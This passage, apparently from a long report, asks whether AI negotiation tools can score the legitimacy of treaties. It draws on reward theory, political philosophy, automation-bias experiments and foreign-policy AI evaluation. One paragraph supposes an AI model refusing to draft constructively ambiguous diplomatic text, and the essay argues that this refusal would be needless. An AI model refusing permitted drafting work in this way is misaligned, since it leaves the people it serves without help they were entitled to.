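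Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a designer can combine several objectives into a single Markov reward only if the combined objective is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes ordered objectives and constraints, except in trivial cases such as a constraint that every policy already meets. It also excludes the worst-off rule and the Nash product, since neither is generally equivalent to a weighted sum. Of the three rules for combining the parties' scores, only the sum remains, so a developer who trains a negotiating system on one Markov reward built from those scores has chosen the sum, perhaps without realising it.

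Software can still follow other rules. Algorithms for ordered and constrained objectives already exist, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that leave nothing to chance. In the mediator's two rounds, for example, one reward could give a point each time she uses P's draft and another a point each time she uses Q's. If she has to earn at least one point on each, only the two fair sequences qualify.

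### Equal influence as the objective

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, put a procedural idea into the objective itself. In a multi-agent bandit, a system repeatedly chooses one of several options, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines, and each choice gives every participant some reward. The system's policy is a lottery that gives each arm a probability. A participant's decision share is the total probability of their favourite arm or arms. The system then maximises the product of these shares:

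> maximise β₁ × β₂ × … × β_N

β₁ is the first participant's decision share, and N is the number of participants. This has the form of a Nash product, with influence in place of satisfaction. Caiata and colleagues prove that the resulting lottery is procedurally fair, which they define as being divisible into N equal parts, each assigned entirely to one participant's favourites.

Suppose two of three participants want the first arm and the third wants the second. Each gets a reward of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. The procedurally fair lottery gives the arms probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. Equal rewards would require ½ and ½. Always choosing the first arm gives the largest total reward but leaves the third participant with nothing.

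Caiata and colleagues compared such objectives on 7,776 artificial cases. These are the average scores, out of 1, for several of them:

| What the policy maximised | Equal influence | Equality of rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equality of rewards | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Total reward | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Reward of the worst-off | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
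| Nash product of rewards | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Giving people equal influence reduced the total reward only slightly on average, and policies optimised for other objectives often did not provide equal influence. In a test based on 50 real people's rankings of four options, the policy that maximised total reward scored only 0.38 for equal influence, while the procedurally fair policy produced 10% less total reward.

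The loss can be much larger in individual cases. In one of Caiata and colleagues' examples, the first participant gets 1 from her favourite arm and 0.99 from the other, while the second gets 0 from that first arm and 1 from the other. Maximising the Nash product of rewards always selects the second arm, and Caiata and colleagues object that this gives the first participant no influence. But the procedurally fair lottery is an even coin toss, which raises her expected reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts the other participant's from 1 to 0.5. They accept such losses because they regard influence as valuable in itself. A sensible negotiator would probably give up her share of influence here in return for a concession elsewhere, but their definition doesn't allow that trade.

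A perfect score also doesn't show that the participants had any influence. Suppose a colonel seizes power over the three participants and, without consulting anyone, happens to choose the lottery with probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. The lottery scores a perfect 1, because the score depends only on the lottery and the participants' preferences. But the participants had influence only if the lottery would have been different had they wanted something else. The system built by Caiata and colleagues meets this condition, since it recalculates the lottery as it learns about preferences. A government that wants equal influence should examine the rule that produces the decisions as well as score the decisions.

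A lottery is far better suited to repeated, low-stakes choices, such as whose agenda item comes first each week, than to deciding where a border goes. The designer must still decide who the N participants are. If these are the two states, the valley's forty thousand residents have no decision share. Caiata and colleagues also use "legitimacy" to mean whether people perceive decisions as rightful, which their simulations did not measure.

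### Choosing which ranking to represent

Caiata and colleagues also prove that in some cases no policy can combine perfectly equal influence with the largest total reward, or with the most equal rewards. They conclude that choosing a standard of fairness is a normative choice that mathematics cannot settle. The results about rewards leave a normative choice open too. Suppose one negotiator in the river valley thinks that an interim president's expired mandate makes Draft One worthless, and another thinks it is a technicality. Each could have preferences that satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm, which turns any such preferences into a reward, would work equally well for both negotiators.

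*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes an even simpler case, in which the designer already knows the right action in every state. A reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other then expresses the goal perfectly. A ministry could use this method to train a system never to sign a coerced treaty, but its lawyers would first have to agree on which treaties count as coerced.

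## Arguments that legitimacy resists formalisation

A ministry's lawyers could agree on which treaties count as coerced, and a program could then apply their rule. Some philosophical arguments imply that this approach would fail for legitimacy in general, because no score would capture all of it, however careful the lawyers were. An argument that depends on the limits of present AI systems may stop applying within a few years as systems improve, but ministries have to plan around one that would hold for any system.

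### The right to choose the weights

In the dam treaty, the herders' pastures had a weight of 2%. Even if the minister had approved that figure herself, the herders across the border could have asked what right she had to set it. Their question leads to a general argument:

1. A program that ranks agreements needs a rule for weighing some people's interests against others'.
2. Whoever chooses the rule exercises power over those people, and so needs the right to choose it.
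3. The program cannot supply that right by scoring well, because its scores depend on the rule.
4. A second rule about who may choose the first would need somebody with the right to choose it, and so on without end.
5. Therefore nobody can establish that the weights are legitimate.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defends the first two premises in detail. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values, and LaCroix argues that a system is aligned only relative to particular "principals", the people it serves or affects. Alignment can fail in three ways: the system's objective may be a poor proxy, people may be unable to see what the system is doing, or the system may serve one group at another's expense. Fixing one failure does not fix the others. The vendor of the dam program could perfect its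 satisfaction scores and publish all its code, but the herders would still lose their pastures if only the capital had a say in the weights.

The third premise is hard to deny. Abiri writes that treating a well-aligned system as automatically legitimate "mistakes performance for authorization".

One way to escape the regress would be to show that the weights are correct. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, accept that certainty about what is right would justify imposing it, since the demands would then be well founded and not just somebody's preference. But reasonable people disagree too deeply for anyone to be certain. Democratic methods try to provide a political justification instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

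They also point out that people often confuse choosing what a system should value with building those values in. Training a model on human ratings and training it on a written list of principles are both ways of building values in, and either experts or the public could have supplied the ratings or principles. A vendor who says its program learned from thousands of people has described a technique, but still has to explain who chose those people.

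More mathematics does not stop the regress either. Suppose state P wants land to count for 70% of the score and state Q wants 30%. Averaging the two proposals treats the states as equals and gives 50%. Weighting them by population, with 40 million people in P and 5 million in Q, gives about 66%. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a third method in 1974, in which each party repeatedly revises its view towards the others' according to how much it trusts them. If P gives 80% weight to its own view and 20% to Q's, while Q gives 60% to its own and 40% to P's, they converge on about 57%. This method produces a single number, but P gets two-thirds of the influence because it gives Q's view less weight than Q gives P's, and Q would have to agree to the method first.

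The weak point is the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion, because constitutions face the same regress. A constitution can't get its authority from procedures that it creates. Zurn (2010), in *The Logic of Legitimacy*, describes some irregular foundings. The framers of the United States Constitution ignored the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree. The occupying powers held an effective veto over West Germany's Basic Law, and two American military lawyers wrote most of Japan's post-war constitution. Few people conclude that these constitutions can't bind anyone. In practice, a country stops the regress with an act of authorisation, such as ratification, that enough people accept and go on accepting.

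It is less clear why this should work. The usual theory is that the people hold a "constituent power" to replace one constitution with another. In *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, Verdugo (2023) reports that critics think the theory describes constitution-making poorly and question how democratic it is.

Zurn offers a different way out of the regress, which seems fatal only if a founding must be either legitimate or not. Zurn instead treats legitimacy as a "regulative ideal", a standard that people can approach without ever fully meeting, so a flawed founding can become more legitimate over time. The United States moved closer to the ideal when it extended citizenship and the vote to former slaves, and later the vote to women. For a designer, this means that a government's approval of the weights should be open to revision, including who gets to approve them.

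Diplomats authorised an objective once when European governments agreed on the goal for the acid-rain model before the model calculated anything. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues more generally that technologies that make decisions at a national or international scale may need principles that people have actively endorsed, not just ones that are justified. Voting and discussion can show that endorsement.

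*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes something similar for AI models generally. Citizens would help draft a constitution through public hearings and citizens' assemblies, and developers would have to use it in training every frontier model in the country. This is meant to root the model's principles in a particular political community, which a private company cannot do by writing them itself. But two negotiating states are separate political communities, so a tool they shared would need authorisation from both, and neither public's constitution could simply govern the other.

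LaCroix doubts that a fair process is enough, because the parties could agree on how to choose an objective and still end up with bad proxies they cannot inspect. Differences in power and expertise also affect the process. If one state supplies all the software engineers, both governments may approve weights that only one of them understands.

We think this argument shows that an objective function cannot authorise itself, but not that nobody can authorise one. *Who Should Decide?* separates the questions of who should make a decision, how they should make it and what they should decide. A program can help a great deal with what to decide and somewhat with how, but somebody else has to settle who decides.

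This would hold for any AI system, unless being correct is enough to give someone the right to rule. In that case, a future system that people knew had found the correct weights would need no authorisation. Philip Pettit would reject that exception, because he holds that even a just order can be illegitimate.

### Results that only a procedure can make right

John Rawls distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just result. He called it perfect procedural justice when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, because equal shares are the right result whatever the method, and this method guarantees each person at least half by their own estimate. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the right result is to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no set of rules always achieves it. A fair lottery is pure procedural justice. No ticket-holder has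 a better claim to the prize beforehand, and the winner is entitled to it only because of the draw.

Suppose the two states set up a river commission and each nominates an equally qualified chair. They toss a coin, and Q's candidate wins. Before the toss she had no claim to the post, and now she does. If treaties in general worked like this, a ranking program would be in trouble:

1. In pure procedural justice, a result is right only because people followed a fair procedure that produced it.
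2. The legitimacy of political agreements is a matter of pure procedural justice.
3. To rank possible agreements, a program needs a standard that it can apply before anyone has followed the procedure.
4. Therefore a program that ranks agreements by legitimacy has nothing to optimise.

Rawls insisted that someone must actually carry out a procedure for its result to count. If a coin toss is supposed to decide who gets a post, a program that predicts the result from the movement of the thumb does not give anyone the post. Similarly, a perfect prediction that a party would consent does not bind that party.

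The second premise is the weakest. A treaty that cut off the valley's drinking water would be a bad treaty even if both parliaments had followed a flawless procedure, and anyone could say so before the vote. David Estlund's theory of democracy starts from cases like this. His *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* starts by assuming that for many political choices some alternatives are better than others. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* argues that part of democracy's value lies in applying intelligence to the question of what should be done.

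On Estlund's view, a democratic decision is legitimate because of the procedure that produced it, even if the decision is wrong. The procedure is legitimate partly because it tends to reach correct decisions, as the philosopher David Enoch explains in a passage that Dai quotes. Similarly, a court must release a defendant whom a jury wrongly acquits after a fair trial, but nobody would accept a jury that decided by tossing a coin.

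A program can advise a parliament without having authority over it. Suppose a parliament picks the better of two treaties 70% of the time and a program picks it 90% of the time. The parliament should want to hear the program's answer before voting, but its vote still decides, even if it goes the other way. Estlund holds that being right does not by itself give a person authority over others, because authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People could reasonably object to being governed by software, even if it is accurate.

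Steingrüber and Baum see a difficulty in valuing voting because it finds the right answer. This view assumes that a right answer exists, which is in tension with the uncertainty that made a democratic method attractive.

Peter (2008) avoids that assumption in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. She argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process met certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, with no separate standard for good outcomes. If Peter is right, the second premise is true of much more of politics than Estlund allows. The conclusion still would not follow, because a designer can apply a standard to the procedure before anyone uses it. For example, a program could compare three timetables for ratification by how much time the valley's residents would get to read the draft, and whether they could get it in their own language.

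The argument therefore applies only to choices between options that nobody has good grounds to rule out, like the two candidates for chair. A sensible tool would remove drafts that fail an independent standard, such as access to drinking water, and leave the choice among the remaining drafts to parliaments or negotiators. More computing power would not enable the tool to make that choice, because there is no independent standard for it to apply.

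### Rival definitions of legitimacy

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in 1956. He imagined a sport in which each team has its own style of play and its supporters claim that this style makes it the true champion. They all understand what "champion" means, and they give each other serious reasons, but no final score settles the matter. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice were like this. Such concepts express approval of something complex, and people can reasonably emphasise different parts of it. If legitimacy belongs on the list, it seems to follow that nobody can score it impartially:

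1. People who fully understand legitimacy disagree about what it requires, and no argument is bound to settle the disagreement.
2. To calculate a score, a program needs a single definition.
3. Choosing a definition means taking a side.
4. Therefore any score for legitimacy expresses one side's view of it.

The obvious objection is to the second premise. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed spreading belief over several theories and taking a weighted average of their verdicts. A designer could do this with definitions of legitimacy. Here are two drafts, M and N, scored on three definitions:

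| Definition | Draft M | Draft N |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the states | 100 | 60 |
| Approval by the voters | 20 | 80 |
| Benefit to those governed | 80 | 50 |
| Average | **66.7** | 63.3 |

M wins, but someone who favours democratic approval might object that a referendum and a vote in parliament are different tests and that each deserves its own row. If both rows have the same scores as the original one, M's average falls to 55 and N's rises to 67.5, so N overtakes M even though the drafts have not changed. The designer could group the two democratic tests and give the group one-third of the weight, but democrats disagree about whether the tests are versions of one idea.

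It is also unclear what the weights in these averages mean. Steingrüber and Baum separate uncertainty about whether moral questions have true answers from uncertainty about whether those answers are unique and whether anyone could know them. A weight of one-third makes sense as the probability that a definition is the correct one. If no single definition is correct, the weight must mean something else, perhaps how much influence the definition's supporters should have. Somebody then needs the right to set it.

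No test could show which mixture works best, either. LaCroix argues, in discussing alignment benchmarks, that a designer would need a precise statement of the true objective to measure how far a proxy departs from it, and anyone who had that statement could use it instead of the proxy.

The better reply to Gallie is to report each definition's result separately instead of averaging the results. The Varieties of Democracy project, which rates countries for political scientists, publishes separate indices for electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. A negotiation tool could likewise report the first three rows of the table and leave out the last. It could still rule out some drafts by itself. For example, a treaty that poisons the river and that a bribed minister signed in secret fails on all three definitions.

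Legitimacy also may not meet Gallie's conditions. He required the disputants to share an original example whose authority they all accept, as admirers of democracy might all look back to the same popular revolutions. Legitimacy has no obvious example of this kind. Some of the disagreement is ordinary confusion that clears up once people say whether they mean the right to bind or the public's belief in that right.

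We find the argument convincing against a single number labelled "legitimacy", but it has little force against several numbers that are each labelled with what they measure. It doesn't depend on the limits of present systems, because Gallie's disputants don't disagree for lack of intelligence, and a more capable AI might simply improve the case for each side. Nobody can rule out that such a system would one day find an argument that everyone accepted, which would show that legitimacy had not been essentially contested.

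### Reasons that cannot be weighed

A score treats every consideration as an amount to add or subtract. Joseph Raz argued that some reasons are instead exclusionary, meaning that they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose P and Q send their dispute over the river to an arbitrator. She hears about crops, turbines and fish, and awards P 55% of the water. P's ministry then runs its program, which calculates that P would do better by taking 60% because of its crops. But the arbitrator had already considered the crops, and by accepting arbitration, P took on an exclusionary reason to leave them out when deciding whether to comply.

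Values can also resist weighing because nothing measures them on a common scale. Dai raises this possibility about ethical principles in general. They may conflict as competing objectives do, or they may be impossible to compare in purely quantitative terms. Together, these two ideas support the following argument:

1. A legitimate decision gives people exclusionary reasons, which remove other reasons from consideration.
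2. Some values that bear on legitimacy, such as peace and popular consent, are incommensurable, so some options are neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as each other.
3. A formal model has to weigh every reason and rank every pair of options.
4. Therefore no formal model can represent legitimacy correctly.

The third premise is false for both kinds of reason, though this is less obvious for exclusionary reasons. Suppose keeping to the arbitrator's award is worth 5 points to P, because it preserves trust, and breaking it is worth 7, of which 4 come from the crops. Breaking the award wins by 7 to 5 if everything is weighed, but compliance wins by 5 to 3 if the crops are excluded. A designer could imitate this by raising the value of compliance to 8, but a large enough harvest would then outweigh it, whereas an excluded reason stays excluded however large it is. Programming the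 exclusion directly is not difficult. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty set out a logic in which one reason can exclude another from consideration.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose something close to this for AI systems. In *Position*, they argue that developers should train AI for competence, within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that it may never trade away. In one of their examples, a system discovers that patients follow a treatment more faithfully if it exaggerates the benefits. The honesty constraint forbids exaggerating, however much good it would do. But this constraint removes an option, whereas Raz's reasons exclude considerations from a particular decision. P's ministry must disregard the crop figures when deciding whether to obey the award, but may still use them to decide what to plant.

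A program that can do this still needs a way to determine when it should. If Q had bribed the arbitrator, or if she had ruled on fishing rights that nobody had referred to her, her award would exclude nothing. The logic describes how people should treat a decision once somebody has established that it is legitimate.

The second premise rests on what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Take two ways to end a civil war. Draft J stops the fighting this week, but only an unelected council has approved it. Draft K has to wait eight months for a referendum, while low-level fighting continues. Many people would say that neither is better. They might be exactly equal, so consider J+, which is the same as J except that it also frees 20 prisoners. J+ is clearly better than J. If J and K were equal, J+ would have to be better than K as well, but most people who could not choose between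 J and K still can't choose between J+ and K. So J and K were not equal. No single utility function u allows this:

> if u(J) = u(K) and u(J+) > u(J), then u(J+) > u(K)

A set of utility functions does allow it. Robert Aumann studied utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later showed that preferences that keep the other standard axioms correspond to a set of utility functions. One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every function in the set and higher on at least one. Suppose the weight on peace may be anything from 40% to 60%, and the rest goes to consent:

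| Draft | Peace | Consent | Score with 40% on peace | Score with 60% on peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90 | 30 | 54 | 66 |
| J+ | 92 | 30 | 54.8 | 67.2 |
| K | 40 | 80 | 64 | 56 |

J+ beats J at both weights, while K beats both at 40% and loses to both at 60%. The model ranks J+ above J but does not rank K against either, as the people in the example did.

Such a model can let negotiators swap their way to a worse agreement. If they already have J+, the program could let them swap it for K, since K is not worse than J+, and then swap K for J, since J is not worse than K. They would end up without the 20 prisoners. The program can prevent this by remembering earlier options and refusing any draft that is worse than one the negotiators have given up. Someone also has to choose the limits of 40% and 60%, and few people's uncertainty has such exact limits.

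Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument shows. Ruth Chang holds that options like J and K are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague, in the way that "bald" is. A third possibility is that one draft is better and people don't know which. If people are only ignorant, a more capable system might work out the answer, but if Chang is right, the difficulty is permanent, because there is no further fact for any system to discover.

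Either way, the argument rules out a single score but not other formal models. As a result, the program will sometimes have no recommendation, and a negotiator will have to choose between J and K without one.

### Agreements that depend on vagueness

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which set out principles for peace. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". American and British diplomats had resisted attempts to add "the" or "all" before "territories". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from the occupied territories".

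Israel read the resolution as requiring withdrawal from some of the land, to borders still to be negotiated. Arab governments read it as requiring withdrawal from all the land, and also pointed to the preamble, which calls the acquisition of territory by war inadmissible. Israel's supporters answered that the Council had negotiated in English and that the resolution also speaks of "secure and recognized boundaries". Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who had steered the draft through, told the Council that delegations had their own interpretations but that only the text would bind them. Egypt, Jordan and Israel eventually accepted the resolution.

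Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a wider family of "incompletely theorized agreements" in 1995. Some of them join people who agree on what to do but not on why. A scoring program can handle these, because it needs only the outcome. In others, people agree on general words and disagree about what the words require in particular cases. Sunstein saw advantages in leaving things unsettled, one of which is that people can accept a decision against them without having to renounce their deepest beliefs. Resolution 242 is an agreement on general words, and it suggests one more argument against scoring:

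1. Some valuable agreements exist only because the parties can read the text differently.
2. A program has to fix one reading of a text before it can score it.
3. On any fixed reading of such a text, at least one party would have refused it.
4. Therefore a program will reject some valuable agreements, or clarify them until they fall apart.

Again, the second premise is the questionable one. Suppose that withdrawal from all the land is worth 80 to the Arab states and 20 to Israel, that withdrawal from part of it is worth 20 to the Arab states and 80 to Israel, and that having no deal is worth 45 to each. Under either reading, one side refuses the text. But a program could give each reading a probability. If everyone thinks the two readings are equally likely to prevail, the text is worth 50 to each side, and both accept. If each side is 70% confident that its own reading will prevail, the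 text is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 to each.

In the second case, a program could warn that at least one side will be disappointed, because the two sides expect 124 points between them and either reading provides only 100. The ambiguity was not necessarily a mistake. Egypt and Israel used the resolution as a basis for their 1979 peace treaty, and by 1982 Egypt had recovered nearly all of Sinai. In the West Bank, the same words postponed a dispute that has never ended. An estimate made in 1967 would have had to forecast both results. No present system could do that reliably, but this is a problem with forecasting rather than with fixed readings.

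Assigning probabilities to a range of readings can itself cause harm. If a leaked log showed that Israel's foreign ministry had given the Arab reading a 30% chance, Arab diplomats would quote the figure for decades. A program shared by both sides would have to keep each side's probabilities from the other. Any system would carry this risk, however capable, because the risk comes from writing the estimate down.

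An AI assistant might also refuse to draft such a text. Kazeev and Phan list strategic ambiguity in diplomacy among the ways people routinely deceive one another, and their honesty constraint forbids strategically incomplete output meant to win approval. An assistant that applied this rule strictly might insist on adding the missing "the". But the delegations in 1967 had argued over the two readings for weeks, so the wording deceived none of them. An honest assistant could draft it and tell its own side plainly how the other side would read it.

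The argument therefore fails against a program that can represent several readings at once, and language models can already produce those readings. The more serious problem with such a program is whose readings it would include. Resolution 242 refers only to "the refugee problem" without naming the Palestinians, which is partly why the Palestine Liberation Organization rejected it for two decades. A program using the readings of Israel, Egypt and Jordan would have classed the text as acceptable while leaving out most of the people who lived in the West Bank and Gaza.

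## What is lost when legitimacy is left out, and when it is forced in

Resolution 242 omitted the Palestinians. A ministry might try to prevent omissions like this by giving legitimacy its own score, but that can do a different kind of harm. Leaving legitimacy out and forcing it in are easiest to compare on the same drafts.

In the earlier example with four parties, Draft A had the highest total, Draft B did best for the worst-off party, and Draft C had the largest Nash product. Those drafts had scores but no contents. Suppose they concern a border district that the first party's army seized from the second party last year:

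- Draft A gives the district to the first party.
- Draft B puts it under joint administration for ten years, after which its residents vote on its future.
- Draft C returns it to the second party, which in exchange lets the first party build a railway across it. The route runs through the land of 3,000 families, and nobody has consulted them.

### Two ways to fail

A program that adds up the scores ranks Draft A first with 26. Draft C's total would be 25 whether the railway displaced 3,000 families or 30,000, because the families have no score. The scores also affect what the negotiators discuss. If the screen shows the fourth party at 5 in two of the drafts, they will probably spend the afternoon trying to raise it to 6, because they can see that problem and fix it. They may never discuss the district's residents, even though nobody decided to ignore them.

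Leaving legitimacy out also lets a vendor make a political choice by changing a software setting. If the next update changes the default rule from the sum to the Nash product, Draft C will replace Draft A at the top of the ranking, even though no government has changed its position. The vendor can do this without defending the change in parliament, as a minister would have to.

Now suppose the ministry adds a legitimacy score from 0 to 100, which averages an opinion poll, a forecast of how long the peace will last, and a lawyer's checklist. Draft A gets 52, B gets 74 and C gets 71. The ministry rejects anything below 60, so it rejects Draft A. But when the families' lawyer objects that nobody should move them without hearing them first, the minister can reply that Draft C scored 71. The lawyer then has to dispute how the ministry weighted the poll, and the ministry has statisticians while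 the families don't. The score protects the minister from criticism by making her judgement look like a measurement, and it ends the argument that would have tested that judgement. This can happen even if nobody has gamed the score, so it is a separate problem from Goodhart's law.

The herders in the dam treaty could complain about their 2% only because somebody had recorded it, which a defender of the score could cite in its favour. But the 2% was a weight on grazing, so anyone who read it could see whose interest it concerned and argue that it was too low. Nothing in the 71 refers to the families, so they can't tell from it whether anyone considered them.

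In a country with a working parliament and press, we think forcing legitimacy into a score is usually worse than leaving it out. Outsiders can point out that a ranking ignores the families, but a score makes it look as if somebody has already dealt with them. If nobody outside the ministry will see the drafts, leaving legitimacy out may be worse, because even a crude score would make one official ask about the district.

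### How far people defer to machine advice

Neither failure would matter much if negotiators ignored the software. The closest evidence on whether they would comes from experiments in which people identify military aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had to identify ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

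People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

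In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in the total where the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, and after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost the same.

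Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the gap, but they can't prove it, and the two surveys were three years apart. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds, though some participants may just have trusted their first answer. Ignoring good advice can be disastrous too. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

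An envoy choosing between treaties has days instead of seconds, and colleagues to consult, so she may well defer less than these participants did. But the practice rounds showed participants how often they were right, and an envoy will never find out whether Draft B would have worked better than the draft she signed. The participants had also chosen an answer before they saw the advice. An envoy who opens the program to learn her options has no first answer to compare with the ranking. A ministry could easily fix this by asking her to write down what the agreement must contain, and whom it affects, before she sees any scores.

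Accuracy can itself encourage deference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A negotiation tool that never misquotes a clause could therefore lead people to trust its rankings more than they should.

### Who decides what counts as success

A researcher can test an aircraft-recognition system by checking whether the aircraft was hostile. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that foreign policy rarely allows such a check. Governments hide their preferences and bluff, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision. Governments also pursue several goals at once, including security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home. Pozniak and Sania conclude that defining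 success is "partly a political act". If they are right, a ministry that tests a negotiation tool only on the parties' satisfaction has made a political decision, and the vendor will improve the tool by that standard.

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly papers on AI and its governance, to find out how much researchers had studied such tools. They picked out likely candidates with a keyword search, then used a language model, GPT-5.5, to assess 1,370 records, including 500 that the keywords had ruled out, as a check for missed papers. After reviewing the most relevant results by hand, they counted 12 papers that directly evaluated AI in foreign policy or in a game resembling it. Five dealt with real-world matters such as escalation, wargames and territorial disputes. The other seven used strategy games, mainly Diplomacy, in which the players can't renegotiate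 the rules as governments can.

The search covered only titles and abstracts, and Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have done classified evaluations. The proportion, 0.015%, is not very informative, because most AI papers have nothing to do with foreign policy. Twelve is also an undercount, because their list leaves out a CSIS benchmark of language models' foreign-policy preferences that the paper itself cites. Even five times as many papers would be a very small literature for tools that foreign ministries are already trying out.

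Pozniak and Sania propose that researchers test a model on bounded tasks instead of asking whether it is good at foreign policy. Their examples are mapping the actors and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft language, and tracking compliance with an agreement. For each task, researchers would specify what the model does, what a person does, and which results they can score directly, which need expert judgement, and which the test cannot settle. An accountable human decision-maker would take back responsibility at each point. A test of draft review, for example, would check whether the model cites clauses faithfully, keeps track of obligations, handles ambiguity properly, and refers problems to a person when it should.

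We find this proposal sensible because people can check the tasks it sets for software, but the tests still involve politics. Pozniak and Sania want a test of actor mapping to check for omissions, and such a check could have found the 3,000 families. But to mark the test, somebody needs a list of the actors who ought to be on the map, and whether the families belong there is the original dispute. Pozniak and Sania also mention the objection that nobody should benchmark foreign policy at all, since a benchmark can oversimplify contested political judgements. They reply that they are proposing tests of limited tasks under human supervision, not a ranking of models for diplomacy as a whole.

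### What negotiators asked for

Stanzel and Voelsen (2022), in *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early pilot by their Berlin think tank, SWP, and the German Foreign Office. It tested whether AI could forecast how states would behave in the UN General Assembly, using the negotiations on a cybercrime resolution as its case. They found the results "still too vague", but expected scenarios and forecasts to become important, perhaps indispensable, in preparing for talks. They proposed judging such tools by whether they saved effort and whether they improved the negotiators' chances of success. They did not want software to decide what counted as success, and warned that delegating political value judgements to an AI system would be a mistake.

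In *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked humanitarian negotiators what they wanted. These workers negotiate with armed groups and governments for access to people in need. The researchers interviewed 14 of them, then had 18 others prepare for two real, anonymised cases, first with ChatGPT and then with a tool the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The tool sorts the facts and norms in a case file into those the two sides share and those they dispute. For each issue, it suggests three positions for each side: an ideal outcome, a bottom line beyond which concessions bring diminishing benefits but remain tolerable, and a red line that the side must not cross for legal, organisational or reputational reasons. It lays out five scenarios between the two sides' positions, and the user can ask for the short- and long-term risks of any of them, including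 risks to local communities. It doesn't recommend a scenario, and the user can edit the text it produces.

More than half of the 18 participants began by pasting the whole case file into ChatGPT and asking for a recommendation. After using the second tool, participants tended to prefer options with risks attached. One said they might accept more risk when more lives were at stake, and that this was "up to me to decide". Another, who worked in Japan, said that advice to seek public support for a project might be valid in the United States but not in Japan, where people don't trust non-profit organisations. Participants also expected to be fully responsible for a decision if they followed the software and things went wrong.

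One participant noticed that the software wouldn't suggest anything the case file didn't mention, which is the same problem as with absent parties. Negotiators often keep no notes of sensitive telephone calls, so even a model that reads every document may lack the most important information. Experienced negotiators thought they could catch such gaps by checking with colleagues, but worried that novices would not.

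Everyone in the study used ChatGPT first, so some of the preference for the second tool may come from practice, and the people asking for opinions had built that tool. Ma and colleagues also didn't test whether the tool led to better agreements. Still, the participants' first move is evidence that people under time pressure may ask for a winner even if they would rather have options, so a ministry can't rely on what its staff request.

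Among projects since the SWP pilot, the Open Knowledge Foundation's prototype focuses on tracing answers to their sources, while CSIS's work still predicts governments' answers and recommends changes to drafts.

### What a tool can do without a legitimacy score

Much of the benefit of these tools doesn't depend on scoring legitimacy. Software can search far more packages than a delegation could read, and a negotiator can supply the search criterion as a question, such as "Which drafts keep every party above its no-deal value and move nobody from their home?"

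It can also find clauses that contradict each other. In the CSIS simulator, a draft in which Ukraine both renounces and obtains NATO membership is easy to spot. But in a 200-page treaty, Article 12 might require permits from a joint commission that Article 140 doesn't set up for another two years. A tired lawyer could miss that, and both sides would want to know about it.

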